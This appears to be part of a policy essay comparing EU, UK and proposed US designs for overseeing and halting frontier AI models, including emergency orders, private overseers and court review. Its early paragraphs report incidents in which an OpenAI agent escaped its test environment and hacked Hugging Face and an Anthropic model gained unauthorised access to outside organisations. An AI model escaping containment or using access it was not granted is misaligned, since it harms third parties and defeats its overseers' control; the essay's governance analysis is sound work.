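The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, six days after the digital omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect. The omnibus left most of the rules for these models alone but strengthened the Commission's control over products built on them. When one company makes both the model and the product, the AI Office now has exclusive authority over the product, with exceptions for areas such as policing and justice. It can inspect the company's offices and impose daily penalties. National regulators can ask it to act, and it must respond within four months. A smaller change removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and make it generally valid across the Union.

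The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 providers received requests (Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, 2026). The office opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The office started with an evaluation unit of only 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

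On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) considers it new for the Commission to make this threat in connection with specific incidents. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Two incidents had prompted the requests. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

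Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Huxiu argues that this leaves a gap for unreleased models that escape during tests. The Commission could point out that the duty to notify can arise before release, that the duty to reduce risks extends to risks from a model's development, and that the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". But the drafters probably meant that last phrase for planned trials, not for an agent that breaks out of a laboratory. The Commission has a much easier case when the model was already on sale in Europe at the time of the incident.

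This gap is more serious than the Commission's mixture of roles. Dividing the Commission's work among three bodies would not help if none of them had authority over a model before its release.

### Checks without strict separation

The United Kingdom separates the executive from the legislature less than the Union does. Ministers usually sit in Parliament and keep office only while the elected House of Commons supports them. This gives the Commons a power over the executive that Congress lacks, but the government's party normally holds the Commons majority, so the rivalry Madison relied on is weak. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, though they can overturn a minister's decision that has no legal basis.

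The UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, has found faults in frontier models although it has no statutory power to license them or block their release. This suggests that useful testing depends more on skilled staff and access than on a separate branch of government. But ministers created the institute without a statute, so they can change its job or close it without a vote in Parliament. In 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and shifted its focus from safety in general to security.

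The dispute over Fable 5 in June illustrates what the European checks would add in the United States. If the Commission had held its present powers then, it could have ordered the model off the European market almost as quickly as Lutnick acted with his letter. But it would have needed evidence that Anthropic had broken a duty in the Act, and a jailbreak alone might not have been enough. It would also have had to state the exact grounds for its decision, whereas Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specifics. Anthropic could have asked a court to review the order under ordinary rules, without an exemption like the one in American export law.

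None of those three protections depends on splitting up the Commission, and Congress could write all of them into an American statute. The European system would still have let one institution act alone, with no deadline for anyone else to confirm the order. It also does little for outsiders who think a model is too dangerous to sell. They can complain to the AI Office, but since *Plaumann* (1963) the EU courts have rarely heard challenges from people whom a decision does not affect individually. The Act also requires no approval before release, so there may be no decision to challenge until the model is on sale or its weights are public.

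## Proposed designs for dividing authority over frontier AI

Several American designs from 2026 would let officials stop a model quickly, as the European Commission can, but the orders would soon lapse unless the officials produced evidence or a court agreed. Other designs would leave the decision to the developer or give much of the oversight to private bodies.

### Designs that let officials stop a model

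Rasser proposes that Congress create a review agency by statute, built around CAISI. The agency would have 30 days to review a frontier model before release. Outside experts would validate its work, and it would issue written findings at the end. It would have 72 hours to check a report of an acute threat. It could then issue a temporary order, but it would need independent validation and a full written determination within 30 days. An order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

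The remedy would depend on the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a dangerous capability behind weak safeguards could justify restricting access. Rasser thinks these intermediate steps would have given officials an alternative to a worldwide shutdown in June. He is a former executive at two AI start-ups and works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded. Part of his argument is that the proposal would help American companies compete with Chinese ones.

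Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group for AI safety rules, published a broader design in August 2026. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set minimum safety standards and that government examiners check whether the largest developers meet them. If a danger arose that the standards did not cover, certain senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release. Their order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

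The order would then stay in force while the court considered it, up to a fixed time limit, which ARI does not specify. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of "present or imminent severe harm". This standard is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's, which requires an imminent risk but does not clearly require the harm itself to be imminent. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

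In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and said the government should be able to block or reverse their release. This power would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could worsen the other three. He also asked for protection against political favouritism. Two days later, Lutnick stopped Anthropic's models without any such protection in place.

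The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) offers lawmakers several safeguards to choose from. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its remedies in an expedited court case. Congress could also require the agency to sue before it imposed a remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency might act first, but a court would have to uphold the remedy within a set period.

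Another safeguard would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. It could act only if a developer had failed to complete the required reports and evaluations, if the outside evaluator was unsuitable or lacked time or access, or if the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe. This would make favouritism harder, but in June officials would have had to wait for an evaluator to reach the same conclusion as Amazon, because Amazon's report was neither Anthropic's own assessment nor a required evaluation.

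Adam Conner's proposal for the Center for American Progress is less detailed, but it would close the gap that the FRONTIER Act leaves for restrictions imposed for trade policy and other reasons. Conner wants disclosure and court review to apply to every restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used", including restrictions on models with published weights. Congress would therefore have to remove export orders' exemption from ordinary judicial review.

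### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI also wants compulsory testing, but it would leave the release decision with the developer. Under its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards. CAISI could not block a release, but the developer would have to publish the findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would also preempt state laws on the same risks.

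In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, went through the blueprint clause by clause and concluded that its "mandatory" is close to "advisory". A developer that ignored CAISI's advice would risk its reputation and, if the model caused severe harm, a lawsuit. Khan accepts that these deterrents may be enough for most purposes, though a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe.

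If developers submitted five models in a month and CAISI could finish evaluating only three, the other two could be released before their evaluations were complete. Khan objects to treating a missed deadline as permission and suggests giving CAISI a time-limited extension instead. Another problem is that Congress could cancel the state laws years before CAISI had reliable tests to replace them.

OpenAI has an interest in keeping control over its own releases. But its design has an advantage for anyone who fears political favouritism. The evaluator has no veto, so a president cannot use it to block a company he dislikes.

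### Private overseers and forum shopping

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would leave most oversight to private bodies licensed by a government commission. Each body would write its own safety standards and conduct yearly audits of the developers it certified. Developers could choose whether to join. People harmed by a user's misuse of a model could not sue a participating developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The plan includes no emergency power to stop a model.

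Ball hopes that competition between overseers will keep costs down and encourage better methods of oversight. But competition also invites forum shopping, in which developers choose the most lenient overseer. To deter this, he proposes that if the commission revokes an overseer's licence for negligence, every developer with that overseer loses its protection from lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong.

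Whether this works depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose a lax overseer saves a developer $30 million a year, and losing the protection would cost the developer $1 billion. The developer would choose a stricter overseer only if it thought the yearly chance of revocation was above 3%. The commission might hesitate to revoke a licence if that would expose several of the country's largest companies to lawsuits at once.

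In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield proposes requiring developers to use licensed private regulators, which would compete for their business. The government would set outcomes, such as that a model must not make it easier to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do, and the regulators would turn these into technical requirements. Hadfield argues that developers would probably be no more likely to capture private regulators than public ones, because a private regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes would lose its licence and all its customers.

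That threat is weak when the outcome is a rare catastrophe. If a lax regulator's customers created a 1% chance of disaster each year, the regulator would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one (0.99¹⁰), and would look competent throughout. Credit rating agencies are also a discouraging precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Many top-rated securities failed, yet the three largest agencies kept their official recognition.

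ARI's design has the best protection against forum shopping. Government examiners would do all the work at first, and private verifiers would join them only once enough were qualified. In the final phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. Developers' fees would pass through a regulator-run fund, and no verifier could depend too heavily on one customer.

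Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports both random assignment and paying auditors from a common pool. But Khan asks why the government should not do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. This is a good objection to building a private evaluation industry now, although the work could grow as developers release more versions.

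Developers can also influence a regulator by helping to write the law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to protect its dominance. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion writer made that accusation, comparing the situation to drug companies designing an approval process that keeps generic drugs off the market. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has replied that the rules would exempt less capable models, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

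The thresholds in Anthropic's framework support his reply. The rules cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A small start-up would be exempt, but a company catching up with Anthropic would come under the rules just as it became a serious competitor. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) also warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies.

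The designs are also not fully independent of one another. Hadfield developed her regulatory markets with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Ball names their work among his main inspirations. When he wrote his proposal, Ball worked for Fathom, a group that promotes private AI oversight, and for two free-market think tanks. Amodei thanks Brad Carson, ARI's president, for commenting on his essay. Agreement among these authors is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

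### Checks beyond the three branches

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, all at Harvard, make the most explicit attempt to extend Madison's ideas to AI in *The Digital Gorilla* (2026). They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that these systems now shape society much as large institutions do, but do not claim that the systems are conscious or should count as persons. They want a federal structure in which each of the four actors limits the others.

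Some of the checks are familiar, such as the public refusing to use an AI system, the state banning it, or its developer limiting its capabilities. But the examples of AI systems checking the state include outpacing regulation and undermining the state's legitimacy with misinformation. These are not the lawful checks Madison wanted, and a constitution would normally try to prevent such misinformation. AI systems therefore make a poor fourth branch, though the framework is a useful reminder that companies and the public have power too.

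Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also apply time limits to the government's own use of AI. Officials might introduce AI surveillance during a pandemic and keep it afterwards. An automatic end date would force them to justify continuing it, and a review board could withdraw permission earlier.

Amodei likewise argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have sole control of AI, and wants more separation of power inside companies. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The trust is a real but limited check on the founders. It elects a majority of the board, but a single share held through the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public.

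### One Friday emergency under three designs

The designs for regulating developers divide the main jobs as follows.

| Design | Sets standards | Tests models | Can stop a model | Can review or override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser | Congress and the new agency | Agency, with outside validation | Agency | Courts |
| ARI | Federal regulator | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private verifiers | Senior officials, for 72 hours | Court, which must extend the order |
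| Anthropic | Congress and an agency | Developer and an outside evaluator | Agency or court, depending on the option | Courts |
| Center for American Progress | Congress | Left open | The executive, temporarily | Courts, perhaps Congress by passing a new law |
| OpenAI | Congress and CAISI | CAISI | Developer only | Nobody before release |
| Ball | Private overseers | Private overseers | Developer only | Commission, by revoking an overseer's licence |
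| Hadfield | Government for outcomes, private regulators for details | Private regulators | Government, by suspending registration | Left open |

The last row refers to a second proposal by Hadfield, a national register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how they had trained and tested a model, and commercial customers would have to check that it was registered. If officials suspended the registration, customers would have to stop using the model. A suspension could also stop a foreign developer's sales, but it would not stop criminals from running published weights.

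Suppose that at 5 pm on a Friday, a respected security company sends the government evidence that a model already on sale can help criminals break into hospital networks. The developer runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off.

| | Rasser | ARI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 5 pm | Agency opens a 72-hour review, and the model stays on | Senior official can order the model off immediately | Developer decides what to do |
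| Monday, 5 pm | Agency gives its judgement and can issue a temporary order | Government must have gone to court, or an order signed on Friday at 5 pm lapses | No deadline |
| Evidence | The report, checked against the agency's earlier tests of the model | Technical advice at first, then substantial evidence of severe harm for the court | Developer's own tests and any advice from CAISI |
| Next step | Written determination within 30 days | Court rules within a fixed period | Developer reports any critical safety incident |
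| Appeal | Court review, with no set timetable | Ordinary appeal from the court's ruling | No order to appeal, though victims can sue later |

Criminals could have the whole weekend to use the model because Rasser's agency would check before acting. ARI's official could act before checking, so a mistaken report could deprive every customer of a safe model for three days.

Let *p* be the probability that the report is right, *H* the daily harm from leaving a dangerous model on, and *C* the daily cost of switching off a safe one. Switching the model off immediately is better when

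*p* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *C*.

If the harm would be $90 million a day and the cost $10 million, officials should act as soon as the report has more than a 10% chance of being right. If the two amounts are equal, they should wait until it is more likely right than wrong.

Congress could combine the two designs. An official could order the model shut off, and the agency could spend the next 72 hours testing the claim so that the government had results to show the court. Under ARI's rule, the controls that Lutnick imposed on a Friday evening in June would have lapsed on Monday evening unless the government had gone to court.

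OpenAI's blueprint would give officials no new way to stop the model. They would still have the export powers that Lutnick used, because the blueprint does not propose that Congress repeal them. If the developer refused to act, officials might well use those powers again by sending another letter.

### Is divided authority too slow?

The main objection to dividing authority is that a cyberattack can spread while agencies and courts are still debating. This is a serious problem if several bodies must agree before anyone can act, but much less of one under the emergency powers that Rasser, ARI and Anthropic propose. Each proposal would let officials impose a restriction within hours or days, and other people would then decide whether it should continue.

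Even if emergency powers expire quickly, an official could let an order lapse and sign an identical one the next day, so a statute should forbid a second order based on the same evidence. A judge with little time may also accept whatever the government says about national security, as the D.C. Circuit largely did when it refused Anthropic emergency relief in April. Requiring substantial evidence would help only if the developer or an independent expert could see that evidence and respond to it.

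A deadline can also put a dangerous model back on the market. Under ARI's plan, an order would eventually lapse if the court had not ruled, even if the government had done everything right. Khan's objection to treating a missed deadline as permission applies too. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the court to rule before the order lapsed and allowing the court to grant one short extension.

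An emergency order comes too late once weights are published, so the review must happen before release. Rasser argues that a 30-day review would add little delay because it could run alongside the developer's own tests. He also expects companies to prefer a delay they can plan for to a sudden shutdown, and thinks approval could help them sell abroad. His claim about delay is plausible if the testers receive a nearly finished model. If the developer changes the model or its safeguards on day 25, the testers may have to repeat much of their work.

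Standards can also become outdated, and Amodei describes governments as slow to respond to AI. ARI would let the regulator update its standards regularly but never reduce the margin of safety. This would stop developers from lobbying for weaker rules, but it could also keep mistaken rules in place. Amodei warns that under a rigid list of safety requirements, companies could spend 95% of their compliance effort on those that matter very little. A regulator should therefore be free to drop a useless test if it explains in writing why dropping it will not reduce safety.

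### Which designs would survive in court

All these designs require a new statute, so they should avoid problems under the major questions doctrine if Congress grants the powers clearly. The law on removal and delegation is a bigger obstacle.

Rasser's design, published less than four weeks after *Slaughter*, still relies on fixed, staggered terms to protect the agency's leaders. Congress could set those terms, but the president could almost certainly dismiss the leaders early because they would issue orders to developers. The design's provisions for deadlines, written findings and court review would remain valid.

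ARI's design is the legally safest of those that include a power to stop models. It lets senior officials whom the president could dismiss anyway issue emergency orders, and it relies on judges for the independent check. Private verifiers could not make rules or impose penalties, which fits the Supreme Court's reasoning in the telecommunications case. Anthropic's framework should survive a legal challenge for similar reasons.

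OpenAI's blueprint offers few grounds for a challenge because the evaluator cannot refuse a release. But the president could still pressure the evaluator by threatening to dismiss its director. This problem would be worse for the review boards that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest if the boards could cancel the executive's own AI projects, since the president could probably dismiss their members for doing so.

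A federal version of Ball's plan would need changes. He wants Congress to appoint some members of the licensing commission, but in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot appoint officials who enforce the law. The president could appoint them instead, with the Senate's consent.

The protection from lawsuits could also be challenged, because a private body would apply its own standards to decide which developers received it. Ball stresses that developers would join voluntarily, but the people who lost the right to sue would have no choice. Courts might still accept the arrangement, since Congress can change liability law itself. The plan would be easier to defend in court if the commission had to approve the standards first.

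The same objection would apply more strongly to Hadfield's private regulators, because developers would have to use them. She compares them to FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm without prior review by the Commission, because expulsion could put the firm out of business before that review.

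A developer that lost its private regulator's approval could make a similar argument. Congress could answer it by requiring a public official to confirm the decision before it took effect, but that official would need enough technical knowledge to disagree with the private regulator.
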